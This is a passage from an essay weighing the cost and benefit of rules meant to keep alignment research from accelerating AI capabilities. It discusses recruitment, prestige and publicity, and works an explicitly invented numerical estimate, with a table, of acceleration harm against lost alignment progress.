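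For a safety researcher who would otherwise advance alignment by one day without helping capabilities, the same dual-use topic would turn a one-day gain into a one-day loss. A rule that is good for established safety researchers could therefore be bad for recruits. The argument also assumes the recruits would otherwise have worked on capabilities, so it doesn't cover a physics student who enters machine learning because of an interpretability paper.

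Potential recruits are plentiful. The Alignment Project invited researchers who had never considered alignment before, and UK AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries and funded 60. Some of the other applicants presumably returned to their previous work.

James Payor, another participant in the 2023 discussion, doubted that wide publicity was a good way to recruit. Like the commenter on H3, he thought capabilities research had more people and an easier task than alignment research, so work that aims for broad attention would mostly attract people who use it to build stronger systems. He admired Anthropic's research on transformer circuits but thought publishing it had probably been quite harmful, and cited Hyena as an example of work it had inspired. He preferred invitation-only workshops and communities of people who already care about alignment.

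One participant answered that research as good as Anthropic's could also draw many researchers into excellent work on alignment. Another said that experienced academics often think mechanistic interpretability is too ambitious, and that published results might change their minds.

Payor and the academic disagree less than it seems, because a professor can recruit colleagues and students individually without a publicity campaign. Their views do conflict on prestige. The academic expects his colleagues to join partly because the work is prestigious, but an invitation-only workshop can't offer them much prestige. According to another comment in the thread, prestige from capabilities researchers would go mainly to the work that helps them most. If so, recruits who want prestige will keep moving towards the questions the rules are meant to discourage.

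### Comparing the loss with the harm avoided

Whether following the rules is worth these losses to the research depends on how much acceleration the rules prevent. The following estimate uses only invented inputs, but it shows which ones matter.

Suppose a safety group unintentionally supplies 0.1 per cent of the effective research effort behind AI capabilities. If progress is proportional to effort, the group speeds it up by 0.001 × 365, or about 0.37 days a year. If extra researchers get in one another's way, the figure is lower. Suppose also that the group has a 0.5 per cent chance each year of making a finding that brings AI forward by 60 days. This adds an average of 0.005 × 60 = 0.3 days a year, for a total of about 0.67 days a year.

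| Assumption | Steady contribution, days a year | Rare finding, days a year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| Share of effort is 1% | 3.65 | 0.30 | 3.95 |
| Share of effort is 0.01% | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Chance of the finding is 5% | 0.37 | 3.00 | 3.37 |
| Chance of the finding is 0.05% | 0.37 | 0.03 | 0.40 |
| Finding is worth two years | 0.37 | 3.65 | 4.02 |

For a two-month finding, the rare event matters more when its yearly chance exceeds about six times the group's share of effort. For a group with a 0.1 per cent share, that means a chance above roughly 0.6 per cent. A group can roughly estimate its share by counting researchers, but it has no comparable way to tell a 0.05 per cent chance from a 5 per cent one, because the most important findings are hard to predict.

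Suppose the group also supplies 2 per cent of the effort in alignment, a much smaller field, and so advances it by 7.3 days a year. Following the rules would prevent 90 per cent of the acceleration, but the group would have to give up some of its best alignment questions. With *k* = 4, the harm prevented is 0.9 × 0.67 × 4, or about 2.4 days of alignment progress a year. The rules are therefore worth following if the group loses less than a third of its alignment work by following them.

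If the chance of the rare finding is 0.05 per cent, the rules are worth following only if the group loses less than about a fifth of that work by following them. If the chance is 5 per cent, the rules prevent about 12 days of harm, and the group would do better to stop all work than to continue without them. The answer is just as sensitive to *k*, which nobody has measured.

The same method estimates much less harm from a beginner's project. Suppose a student working alone supplies 0.001 per cent of the capabilities effort and 0.02 per cent of the alignment effort, and has a 0.001 per cent chance of the two-month finding. The student speeds up AI by about six minutes a year, which does as much harm as losing 24 minutes of alignment progress, but also advances alignment by about 105 minutes. Abandoning the project out of worry would therefore lose over four times as much alignment progress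 as it saved. The student would also miss what the project would have taught them, which is probably the most valuable result of a first project.
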